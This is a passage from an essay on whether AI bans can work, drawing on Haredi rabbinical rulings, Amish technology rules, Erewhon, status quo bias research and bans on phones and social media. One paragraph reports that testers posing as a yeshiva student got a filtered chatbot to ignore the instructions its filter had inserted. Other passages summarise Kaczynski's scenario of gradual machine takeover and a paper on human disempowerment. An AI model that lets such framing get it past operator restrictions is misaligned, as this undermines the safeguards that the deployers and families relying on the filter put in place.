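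Schools can make that advice much harder to ignore. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions a 2015 newspaper report about the yeshivas of the Skver Hasidim, who live mainly in the village of New Square, north of New York City. Parents had to accept a list of rules, including a ban on mobile phones without web filters, or risk their children's expulsion. A family can ignore a rabbi's letter and put up with some disapproval, but it can't easily stay in a village of about 10,000 people, most of them Skver Hasidim, if the group's schools won't take its children. Gestetner may be right about the rules' wording, but he makes them sound milder than they are.

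Haredi authorities also control the equipment. A "kosher" phone either has no web browser or filters what the browser can reach. In Israel, a rabbis' committee also blocks particular telephone numbers. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* notes that the United States has no such mechanism. This became important once people could reach chatbots by telephone.

Rabbis sometimes also call mass gatherings to show that many groups agree. The largest one about the internet was in May 2012, when leaders denounced it to some 40,000 Haredi men at Citi Field, the New York Mets' baseball stadium. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies technology in Haredi communities, told Keene that the leaders originally wanted a total ban. They quickly realised that this was impossible and settled for filtering, and a small industry began selling filters and kosher phones. By 2026, Keene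 writes, these communities depended heavily on the internet economically. Selling goods online suits them especially well, because men can do it anonymously and women from home.

Rabbis failed to ban the internet, but in similar communities they had largely succeeded in banning television. Gestetner mentions a rabbinical decree against television from the 1950s, when sets were becoming popular, and Keene reports that Haredi homes without one are still the norm. The television ban most likely worked better because hardly anyone needed a television to earn a living. It may also have helped that the rabbis acted before most of their followers had one, whereas many Haredim were already online by 2012.

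### The rulings on AI

The Skver rabbis were the first to act. In late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the 16 members of New Square's rabbinical court issued a letter banning AI "in every way and form, even via phone", according to a translation in Shtetl. They compared it to an unfiltered internet and warned of heresy. A rabbi's secretary confirmed that the letter was genuine but called it a private matter for New Square. Earlier that month, the Jewish Press had reported on a letter in which the rabbis of Ger (or Gur) forbade their followers to buy or use Tesla cars, for fear that people could reach the unfiltered internet through the cars' screens. Shtetl did not verify that letter. If it was genuine, both groups' rabbis were still mainly worried about the internet, and AI was one more way to reach it.

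A much larger effort followed on 4 January 2026, when Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, the head of a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, called senior rabbis together in Lakewood. The elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas attended. They were alarmed that people could now call or text AI services from phones with no internet access. Haredi communities had relied on phones without browsers for fourteen years, but these no longer kept out the internet's contents.

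The Lakewood rabbis also objected to AI itself, much more than the Skver rabbis had. One of those present told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear will be unable to cope with friction in real life, including in their marriages. Others were concerned about *ameilut*, the toil of studying the Torah, which these communities regard as holy in its own right. A man who gets a talk for his Sabbath table from a chatbot has skipped this toil, which was the part that mattered. A better chatbot would make this worse by tempting more people to skip the work.

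According to The Yeshiva World's *Gedolei Yisroel Convene Emergency Gathering to Address Dangers of AI*, the rabbis agreed on a communal day of prayer and fasting. Those who could fast all day and still carry out their daily duties were to do so, and the rest were to fast for half a day. That day, the heads of schools and congregations were to speak about the dangers of AI and set firm limits to eliminate its use. They were also to promote phones and phone lines that block it.

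It is unclear whether anyone ever fasted. The organisers had announced no date when Keene wrote, and he doubted that the fast would happen. In October 2026, The Nation still described only a plan. Its article was about that meeting and would probably have mentioned a joint fast by communities from Brooklyn to Lakewood, so the fast most likely had not taken place by then. The Nation also reports that other Haredi groups had mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has kosher uses.

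In February 2026 the Ger rabbis issued a more precise ruling, with signatories from communities across Israel and in London and the United States. Israel National News reports that they called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and more dangerous than the fully open internet. The ruling forbids members to converse with AI, including automated customer service, even for work. They may still use some other tools, such as those that only make pictures, if the group's own oversight centre approves and supervises them.

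The Ger rabbis had already done something like what Lane later advised. They chose a broad category, dialogue with a machine, and then considered exceptions. This category is better than "smartphone" because it addresses what they fear, that people will find a friend in the machine. But it will be hard to apply, because many programs that make pictures take instructions in a chat window, and asking for a bluer sky there is already a kind of conversation.

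In May 2026 the rebbe of Satmar, another large Hasidic dynasty, gave an emergency address broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns* reports that he told his followers to keep away from any device that can reach AI, including approved kosher phones. He said the solution to computers, videos and smartphones had been to keep them out of the home, but "this time there is no such solution". He therefore told followers to report anyone they knew had a connection to AI to the administration of the school or other institution, and said that anyone who stayed silent would bear the sin.

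### Whether people obey

Spiriton's April 2026 investigation for Shomrim gives the fullest account of compliance. A 32-year-old man from one of the largest Haredi communities in Israel, whom she calls David, told her that almost everyone in his very conservative Lithuanian community has internet access, usually with a filter, and that everyone consults ChatGPT. Rabbi Chuta, who strongly opposes AI, said two of his daughters use it regularly in their work, one as a graphic designer and the other as an accountant.

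Filters have not solved the problem. The Bnei Brak computer that Spiriton's colleagues tested had once let users reach only email and government websites. The filtering company now tries to control chatbots by inserting instructions into the AI itself. Despite these instructions, the testers, posing as a yeshiva student, got the chatbot to give them contact details for joining the Israeli army, which many Haredi leaders forbid. David said the filters also make AI less useful for work, and that several of his friends had abandoned the stricter ones for that reason. A filter that is too strict can therefore leave a household less protected than before.

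David's friends would not have this problem with television, because blocking it costs nobody a day's pay. With AI, an accountant can ask the same chatbot about tax and about God. Rabbis can try to allow one use and forbid the other, as Ger did for technical tools, but so far no filter seems able to separate them reliably.

Spiriton's evidence is suggestive but limited. She relied on interviews and a few trials of one filtered computer, and nobody surveyed a sample of Haredim. When David says that "everyone" uses ChatGPT, he may be describing his friends. People who obey a ban also have less to tell a reporter and less reason to talk to one. Still, Chuta would have preferred to report the opposite, which makes his testimony more credible than most.

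The Nation describes an online forum for Orthodox women where users discuss AI with a mixture of shame and excitement. One asked whether she was a horrible person for ignoring the rabbis' pronouncement, adding that she could not believe God would rather she were "completely dysfunctional than use this tool". Her question suggests that she still gives the ban some weight, even though she breaks it.

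A religious substitute has also appeared. In September 2026, *Ask It Anything* (2026), a promotional notice in The Yeshiva World, advertised an AI phone line built by Guard Your Eyes, a group that helps religious Jews avoid pornography. Callers can ask it anything about *kedusha*, or holiness, from any phone without an internet connection. Eight months earlier, the Lakewood rabbis had called for an end to this way of using AI. The notice doesn't show how many people call the line or whether any leading rabbi approves of it, but the service looks like the start of a repeat of what happened after 2012, when filtered versions replaced a ban.

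### What keeps such bans going

The two communities differ on every one of the five parts of a ban:

| | Amish | Haredim |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The members of each church, led by their ministers | Rabbis of each group, sometimes acting jointly |
| What they forbid | Mostly owning a thing or having it at home | Mostly unfiltered access; in Ger, any conversation with AI |
| Exemptions | Work, and machines that outsiders own and operate | Work with a filter in many groups; in Ger, only supervised tools that don't converse |
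| How they find and punish breaches | Neighbours notice; admonition, confession, shunning | Schools, filters and informers; expulsion of children |
| How a ban ends | Members change the Ordnung at a review | Rabbis settle for less, or people stop obeying |

Amish bans are easier to enforce because neighbours can see a car in a barn or a power line to a house, so nobody needs to inform. The Haredi rulings on AI cover what a person says to a machine in private, which is why the Satmar rebbe had to ask for informers. The Amish will lose this advantage if their members start using AI by telephone, because a call to a chatbot looks just like a call to a feed dealer.

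Both communities are divided into groups small enough for people to know one another's business. Someone who breaks a rule in an Amish district of a few dozen families does so in front of almost everyone he knows. Small groups can also experiment more safely, because a bad decision in one of 2,600 churches does little damage to the others. Haredi leaders lose some of this advantage when they try to act together. The Lakewood meeting represented many groups, but none of them was bound to follow its decisions.

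Leaving is hard in both communities. An Amish person who leaves after baptism risks being shunned by parents and friends. A Haredi who leaves often has little secular education and knows few people outside. These difficulties make people put up with rules they might otherwise reject, so obedience does not prove that they agree. But fear of leaving cannot fully explain a community that is growing. Kelly puts Amish population growth at 4 percent a year. Large families account for most of it, but the population could not grow so fast if most of the children left.

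AI may make it easier to leave an insular religious community than the tractor or telephone did, which from the rabbis' point of view is a good argument for the ban. Malki, a 21-year-old woman who left an insular Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton that she had grown up believing the outside world was monstrous. She was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. She had used the internet before, but she turned to a chatbot to ask about work, relationships and how to tell her parents. She said she couldn't imagine having gone through it without AI.

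Members of both communities also share a purpose that gives them a reason to go without a technology. Kraybill told Michigan Public that the Amish see life on earth as part of a journey to heaven, and that a pilgrim should not get too caught up in the world. Lindsay Ems, who began studying the Amish in 2012, writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that their leaders told her they worried new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose. This fear is close to the Lakewood rabbis' defence of toil. A secular country would find it harder to agree on a purpose for giving up a technology.

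Finally, both communities draw on an outside economy where very little is banned. The Amish don't drive, but they can hire a neighbour who does, and Haredi families without the internet at home can buy from shops that order everything online. This makes it much easier to live without cars or computers than it would be if nobody had them.

The same outside economy also gives the Amish a reason to let technology back in. In Mount Hope, Ohio, Ernest Hershberger runs a 40,000-square-foot furniture factory on a diesel engine and times his workers' movements with stopwatches to compete for non-Amish customers. According to McConnell in WKSU, Amish livelihoods increasingly depend on what these customers want. If they come to expect the speed and prices of firms that use AI, a church that forbids it at work may see its members lose business, as the strict bishop saw his farmers give up.

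## The argument that attachment makes a ban on AI unlikely

Lewis Wengerd's church could probably still reject ChatGPT without much difficulty, because few of its members have arranged their lives around it. A country whose people had used AI at work, at school and at home for ten years would find that much harder. Some writers think such a country could not give AI up, either because its people could not manage without it or because they would no longer want to, and both ideas are older than computers.

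### Butler's war on the machines

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied evolution to engines and watches, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He thought machines were improving far faster than plants or animals ever had, because people kept the useful ones and discarded the rest. He expected that machines would eventually treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, kindly and for their own purposes. He wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that nobody should spare a single machine.

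Butler expected readers to reply that destroying the machines was impossible. In that case, he wrote, human servitude had already begun, because people had created something they could not destroy and were content with their bondage. Being unable to destroy the machines is a form of dependence, while being content with them may be a sign of attachment, and either could be true without the other.

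Being unable to give up AI would not by itself make people its servants. People could not abolish farming either, but that does not make them servants of the crops they grow. Being unable to give something up matters only if people have a good reason to want to.

Butler later recalled that this letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, he imagined a country that had carried out a milder version of the plan. A professor there had convinced the country with a book arguing that machines would one day supplant the human race. He thought that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out within six weeks, so he proposed to destroy only the improvements of the last 300 years, though he would have liked to add another 200. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years. That limit just excluded a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which they had argued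 about for several years.

Supporters of the machines fought back, and the civil war that followed lasted many years and was said to have killed half the population. The enemies of machinery used every modern weapon they had and invented new ones during the war. After they won, they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. The law then treated anyone who invented something new as having typhus, a grave crime in a country that punished illness.

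Centuries after the ban, when the narrator arrives with a watch in his pocket, nobody wants the machines back. Scholars collect broken engines for a museum, as English antiquarians might collect flint arrowheads, and the authorities are lenient about the watch because no one has broken the law for so long. Butler was writing satire, so none of this is evidence about real societies. But he noticed that once a ban had lasted long enough, habit would protect it as well as it protects the use of machines.

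### Kaczynski, Joy and Hillis

In the autumn of 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he quoted the passage in full because he saw some merit in its reasoning.

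Kaczynski assumed that engineers would build machines that could do everything better than people. He thought people would let the machines make more of their decisions because the results were better, without knowingly handing over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would become too complex for any human to make, and by then turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control instead, he thought a tiny elite would run the large systems and would have no need for anyone else's work.

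The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, when Joy was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves and do damage. Joy's proposal that researchers give up certain lines of work depends on their rivals doing the same.

Joy showed the passages that disturbed him to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. In response to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Butler had anticipated this reply too. The professor in his novel reports with disgust that many people expect habit to make the rule of the machines painless, because it will arrive too slowly to shock anyone.

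Kaczynski argues that people would depend on their machines too much to turn them off, even if they hated them. Hillis's remark is about people getting used to a new way of life, which is how attachment begins, and it implies that few would want to turn the machines off. A government could reduce dependence by training people to do the machines' work and maintaining older equipment, but these measures would not make someone who liked talking to a chatbot less attached to it.

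Recent writing on AI focuses more on dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that institutions have needed them to do. It stresses competition and lost bargaining power more than affection for the machines. An anonymous commenter at Transformer, an AI newsletter, came closer to the attachment argument, writing that people accept an old invention because they grew up with it and it is normal to them, not because humanity ever decided it was a good idea. The comment describes the mechanism clearly but offers no data.

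### The argument in four premises

The attachment argument needs four premises:

1. Removing AI from use would mean giving up practices that people have built on it.
2. People value their present practices above alternatives that are equally good.
3. People will have built AI into those practices before it unsettles them enough to make them want a ban.
4. No substitute would preserve the practices.

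If all four premises are true, a society is unlikely to remove AI from use. It still might, because people sometimes give up things they love when they have a strong enough reason. Whether they would accept the loss also depends on how unsettled they are. The argument applies only to removing AI already in use. A society could be too attached to its present AI to give it up and still refuse to let anyone build the next version.

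### What a ban would take away

Whether the first premise holds depends on how much the ban covers. A ban on every program that uses machine learning would take away card-fraud checks, translation, spam filters and much office work, but most people would carry on as before if the ban covered only chatbots that pose as friends. The Erewhonians' 271-year limit made their ban partial, and most real bans are partial too. The Amish allowed the telephone at the end of the lane, and the Ger rabbis forbade conversation with AI while permitting some supervised tools.

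A partial ban works best when the use that unsettles people is separate from the uses they rely on. The Haredi filters show that the uses of a single chatbot are hard to separate. A legislature could still permit some uses and forbid others, but it would need companies to build products that allowed only the permitted ones.

The one writer who seriously answers the professor in *Erewhon* argues that a machine is a limb people keep outside their bodies. A man keeps his memory in his pocket-book, and his umbrella is an organ he grows in wet weather. This suggests why some people would resist even a narrow ban. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for five years to remember appointments, organise notes and find the right words might feel that losing it was like losing a limb, though most office workers who use AI to tidy up their emails probably would not.

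So the premise is true of a sweeping ban, but under a narrow ban it is true only of some people who rely heavily on AI. This helps the argument less than it may seem, because hardly anyone with the power to ban AI has proposed banning all of it.

### How strongly people prefer what they have

Psychologists and economists have a good deal of evidence for the second premise. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave almost 500 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax and commission. Students were more likely to choose an investment if they already held it.

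Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the answers to many such questions to estimate the size of the effect. If two options would split a group evenly when neither was the status quo, making one the status quo would give it 59% of the choices. With four equally popular options, the status quo's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a similar effect with real objects in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave coffee mugs to half of 44 students at Cornell University and let them trade. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students who valued them more, but none of the four rounds had more than four sales. The typical owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

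Owners may have asked for more than buyers offered because having a mug made them richer. To test this, the researchers ran another version with a third group, called choosers, who had no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money. Owners faced the same choice, since they could also go home with a mug or cash. The typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, the typical chooser was indifferent between a mug and $3.12, and the typical buyer offered $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from already having the mug, which made parting with it feel like a loss.

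Using electricity is closer to a society's habits than owning a mug is. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered both groups several combinations of reliability and price. In the group with good service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% would accept the other group's service for a bill 30% lower. In the group with frequent power cuts, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better service. People had evidently become used to quite different levels of the same technology, and most of those with the worse service did not feel its lack enough to pay for an improvement.

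These effects vary with the conditions. John List (2003) found little reluctance to trade among people with long experience of dealing in sports cards. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) eliminated the gap between buyers and sellers of mugs by training the participants and keeping their answers anonymous. A preference for the familiar is also not always a mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to keep a valuable thing they have, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. Whether voters' attachment is a bias or a considered view matters little for predicting whether a ban will pass.

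The size of the effect matters more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that an option only 39% of people would choose from a neutral starting point could barely win a majority if it were the status quo. If that figure applied to a vote on AI, attachment would prevent a ban when AI was somewhat unpopular, but not when two-thirds of people would rather live without it. The figure is rough, since it comes from questionnaires about imaginary money, but it suggests that attachment can decide a close vote and can't protect a technology that a large majority dislikes.

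### Attachment to what AI displaces

The second premise favours AI only once AI has become part of the status quo. Before then, people are attached to what AI would replace. A teacher who has marked essays for thirty years has a practice to lose, and so does a family that discusses a Torah passage at the Sabbath table. In Graubünden, the same preference for the familiar worked first against the car and later for it.

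In any one year, different people will be attached to different things. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied Harvard employees' choice of health plans. When the university introduced new plans, recently hired staff joined them more readily than long-serving staff who already had a plan. A pupil who has never written an essay without a chatbot is like the recently hired staff. If chatbots were banned, he would have to work in an unfamiliar way, while his teacher would see the ban as a return to normal.

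Who has more political influence therefore matters a good deal. Another commenter at Transformer argued that AI threatens lawyers, academics, designers and doctors, who shape policy and the news far more than the Luddites or medieval scribes could. If this is right, people attached to the work that AI displaces will have better access to lawmakers than the English shearmen did. But these professionals also use AI, and some profit from it, so they may not act together.

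The commenter who wrote about what is normal also argued that if big changes now arrive every few years, people may never settle into one version of life with AI for long enough to become attached to it. In the past, major inventions came slowly enough for people to spend a lifetime at roughly one level of technology. The mug experiments count against this argument, because the students became reluctant to part with their mugs within minutes. But a way of life consists of routines that people share with colleagues and family, and these probably take longer to form than an attachment to a mug and suffer more from constant change.

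### The collective trap

How much people use a technology is an unreliable measure of how attached they are to it. Students use TikTok heavily, for example, but a person may use a product because everyone else does, while wishing that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) devised a way to detect this kind of collective trap.

Researchers recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and asked them about closing their accounts for four weeks. The analysis included 371 users of TikTok and 235 of Instagram. Each student first said which of a series of payments they would accept to close their account while everyone else stayed on the platform. A computer separately generated an offer. A student who had accepted a smaller sum could receive the computer's full offer for leaving, while a student who had asked for more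 would get nothing. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could only lose them a payment worth taking.

Next, the researchers described a large study in which they would ask all participating students at the same university to leave the platform, and asked how much money each student would want for leaving under those conditions. Finally, they let students choose between keeping things as they were and having every participant's account closed, including their own. In this step, students could either ask for money or offer to pay.

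| Average for active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the researchers also asked the other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for all participants to leave | 60% | 46% |

The same students who wanted $55 to give up TikTok by themselves would pay $24 to have everybody give it up. In the researchers' equation, a student's wellbeing is zero if nobody uses TikTok and −$24 if she and everyone else use it. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79. Her heavy use shows only that −$24 is better than −$79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 and −$53. The first row of the table is therefore misleading by itself, because it suggests that the students were very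 fond of both platforms.

When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Students who did not use TikTok disliked its existence even more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution, reports that the average amount students would pay to have TikTok removed rises from $24 to $43 once non-users are included. It also describes the $55 as what students would pay for access. The experiment measured what they wanted for giving access up, and the Cornell mug experiment showed that people can want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

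The second row of the table is harder to explain. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when most of the others had been asked to leave, but they should have wanted very little if they stayed only because others did. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy having something that others lack. Or students may simply have disliked seeing other people on their phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 272 users of map and navigation apps. These students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, but on average they still wanted to keep them, so a general dislike of phones can't explain the whole result.

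These figures have several limitations. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass closure would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and students in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at about 45%. The study also concerned a period of four weeks, not a permanent ban.

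The researchers in this study did not ask anyone about AI, which probably resembles TikTok in some uses and maps in others. A job applicant may use a chatbot to polish her letter only because the other applicants do, and a student may use one because the class is graded on a curve. Both might welcome a rule that stopped everybody. Someone who uses AI to translate a letter from her landlord benefits just as much whether or not her neighbours use it, so a ban would only make her worse off. To learn how often people use AI only because others do, researchers would have to ask users the same questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about TikTok.

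If many people use a technology mainly because others do, heavy use is a poor reason to expect a ban to fail. A ban would make everyone stop together, which no user can bring about alone. But many users might still oppose it. Fewer than half of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave, so a vote among them might well go against a ban, even though students were willing, on average, to pay for one.

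### Whether unease can come before dependence

The third premise, about timing, does not hold as a general rule. Graubünden's voters, the rabbis who banned television and the rabbinical court in New Square all acted before most of their people depended on the technology. People can be unsettled by a technology they do not depend on, sometimes just by seeing others use it.

But these communities either distrusted the technology from the start or had leaders who could act quickly. A large country is slower to agree, and some effects appear only after years of use. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time people can see the harm, they have arranged so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

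An example with invented figures shows how this could determine whether a ban succeeds. Suppose AI unsettles a household so much that it would pay $600 a year to be rid of it, and that this amount never changes. AI is also useful to the household, worth $200 a year more than the next-best alternative. Over the next ten years, the household would gain $6,000 from a ban and lose $2,000, for a net gain of $4,000.

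After a ban, the household's members must also relearn skills, find other services and rearrange their work, and the longer they have used AI, the more they have to undo. If this costs $500 for every year of past use, the household supports a ban during the first eight years and opposes one afterwards, even though AI unsettles its members exactly as much as before.

Attachment shortens this period. The Cornell students felt the loss of their mugs twice as strongly because they already had them. If the household feels the same way about AI's services, the loss rises to $4,000 and the gain before readjustment falls to $2,000.

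| Years of use before the ban | Cost of readjusting | Net gain from a ban, with dependence only | Net gain from a ban, with attachment as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 8 | $4,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| 10 | $5,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |

With attachment, the household stops supporting a ban after four years instead of eight. If people grow less uneasy as they get used to AI, as Hillis would expect, it stops sooner. If a serious accident doubled its unease to $1,200 a year, the household would support a ban for the first sixteen years, even with attachment. The Fukushima accident had a similar effect in Germany, where the reactors had run for decades.

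The calculation also helps explain why authorities often start with children. A pupil who has used AI for one year has little to unlearn, while his mother may have reorganised her business around it. A school ban can therefore require little readjustment from the people it covers, even when a general ban would require a lot. Children are also easier to overrule.

AI keeps changing, which further weakens the third premise. After people have depended on one version for years, a new one may arrive that unsettles them much more. Nobody has yet arranged their life around the new version, so the time in the calculation starts again from zero. A society could then ban the new version and keep the old one, which is roughly what the Erewhonians did with their 271-year limit. This would work only if the authorities acted soon after each release and the new version was noticeably different.

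### What could take AI's place

The fourth premise is weakest for routine work. Before chatbots, people had search engines, spelling checkers, translation programs and form letters, and most of these still exist. Narrow AI systems could also stay. A program that looks for tumours in scans or flags a stolen bank card doesn't need to hold a conversation, so a ban on chatbots need not affect it. Keeping older versions of general systems would preserve even more of what people use AI for. An accountant who had to go back to the model she used two years ago would work more slowly, but her job would be much the same.

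She would probably resent it, though. The Californians with reliable electricity would not accept a worse supply even for a much lower bill, and people used to a better chatbot may feel the same about a worse one. A substitute that would have delighted them five years earlier could now seem like a punishment. Closing a nuclear power station did not require households to accept anything like this, but AI users would notice the change in every answer.

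People could also replace AI, since they did most of its work before it existed. A translator, tutor or secretary can often do the job better, but costs much more and isn't available at all hours. Replacing AI would also require enough trained people. If firms stop hiring junior translators, there will be fewer experienced ones in fifteen years, and a ban that would have been inconvenient at first could become unworkable. A canton that tried to remove cars in 1960 would have found few coachmen left, but Graubünden never had this problem because its horses, coachmen and railway kept working throughout its ban on cars.

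The premise is most plausible for companionship. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may value that particular chatbot, with its manner and its memory of earlier conversations, and an older program or a search engine would not replace it. Users' reactions when companies withdrew such chatbots are better evidence of this than any argument. The rabbis at Lakewood would say that AI is an inferior copy of a wife or a study partner, and that these are the proper substitutes for it. But Malki turned to a chatbot because she was afraid to approach the people who could have helped her, and a ban would not have made her less afraid.

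A society can partly choose how good its substitutes for AI are. Schools that teach children to write without AI preserve a skill the country would need after a ban, even if most of those children use AI as adults. A hospital can have its doctors read some scans without AI so that they don't forget how. These precautions cost money every year and may never be needed, so an institution under pressure to cut spending will be tempted to drop them.

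## What happened when phones, social media and chatbots were withdrawn

Most teenagers already had smartphones when governments began to keep phones out of schools, so these bans take away something that pupils use every day. They have spread quickly. UNESCO's education monitoring team found national bans in 24% of countries in June 2023 and in 58%, or 114 education systems, by March 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over half of countries have banned phones in schools*. The team had counted 79 systems at the end of 2024, according to its post *To ban or not to ban?* (GEM Report, 2025). A Hungarian newspaper article of 30 September, *Egyre több országban korlátozzák a diákok iskolai mobiltelefon-használatát* (Juhász, 2026), still gave 114 as the latest figure.

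The count includes both strict and mild rules. According to cna.gr's *Unesco*, a Greek news report, the count covers any country whose laws or regulations restrict phones at school, whatever the type of ban or the pupils' age. Some systems let pupils use phones for lessons, and others only require pupils to switch their phones off and put them away.

The United States has no national ban on phones in schools. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) reports that as recently as 2018 American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on pupils' phones, 22 of them adopted that year. A few months later, UNESCO's team put the number of states at 39.

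### What pupils gained and lost

Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy published the best-known study of phone bans and test scores, *Ill Communication*, in 2016. They asked 91 schools in four English cities when they had banned phones, and compared how exam results changed after each ban with how they changed at schools that had kept the same rules. Scores at age 16 rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small gain. The weakest pupils gained about 14% of a standard deviation, and the strongest gained nothing. Swedish researchers who later repeated the analysis in their own country found no effect.

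David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large school district in Florida, where a 2023 state law restricted phones in class. They compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year, because schools punished pupils who broke the rule, and then began to fall. Test scores improved slightly in the second year, so a society that judged the ban after six months would have seen most of the rise in suspensions but little of the improvement in scores.

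A 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues is more informative about attachment. It compared 1,227 pupils at 30 secondary schools in England, some of which restricted phones. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total phone time was not clearly lower and their wellbeing was no better. The schools had chosen their own policies, so they may have differed in other ways. If the result is right, though, pupils mostly lost the use of their phones for a few hours and made up for it later. In that case, a school phone ban is closer to the Amish rule about where a telephone may stand than to Graubünden's ban on cars.

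Teachers report benefits that tests do not measure. The Youth Policy Lab (2026) at the University of Michigan had surveyed more than 68,000 American educators by February 2026, and they reported more face-to-face interaction where phones were put away all day. They also named laptops as the next problem. Schools had issued many of these laptops, and pupils can chat on them during lessons almost as easily as on phones.

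### Why it is easier to ban things for children

School phone bans restrict pupils, who cannot vote and already spend the day under teachers' authority. The adults who pass the bans keep their own phones, and many parents want help with an argument about phones that they are losing at home. A politician who proposes a ban therefore offers voters something and takes very little from them.

Most adults also accept restricting children for their own good. A legislator who tried to limit adults' phone use for the same reason would have to argue that adults can't be trusted to run their own lives. Schools can also enforce a ban more easily than most authorities, because a teacher can see a phone.

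Even among children, responses to phone rules vary with age. IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026) draws on a Czech survey from spring 2025, in which about a third of pupils in grades 3 to 9 said their school banned phones. Younger children were more likely than older ones to obey the rules and to agree with them. They have had phones for less time and have fewer friendships that depend on them, which fits the idea that attachment grows with use. But younger children also tend to accept rules of every kind, so phone use may explain little of the difference.

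Adults who had banned phones in every school could still be quite unable to leave their own at home.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia's ban goes further than any school's could, because it applies at home, at weekends and on the child's own phone. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required large social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, considered ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch videos without logging in.

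Social media companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia by the middle of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, criticised the ban but had removed nearly 550,000 accounts by the day after it took effect, according to PBS's *Social media platforms removed 4.7 million accounts after Australia banned them*. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that the companies had blocked more than 300,000 further accounts by March.

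Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the companies must have counted many second accounts and probably many unused ones. eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed children and their parents just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both times.

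| Children aged 10 to 15, or their parents | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
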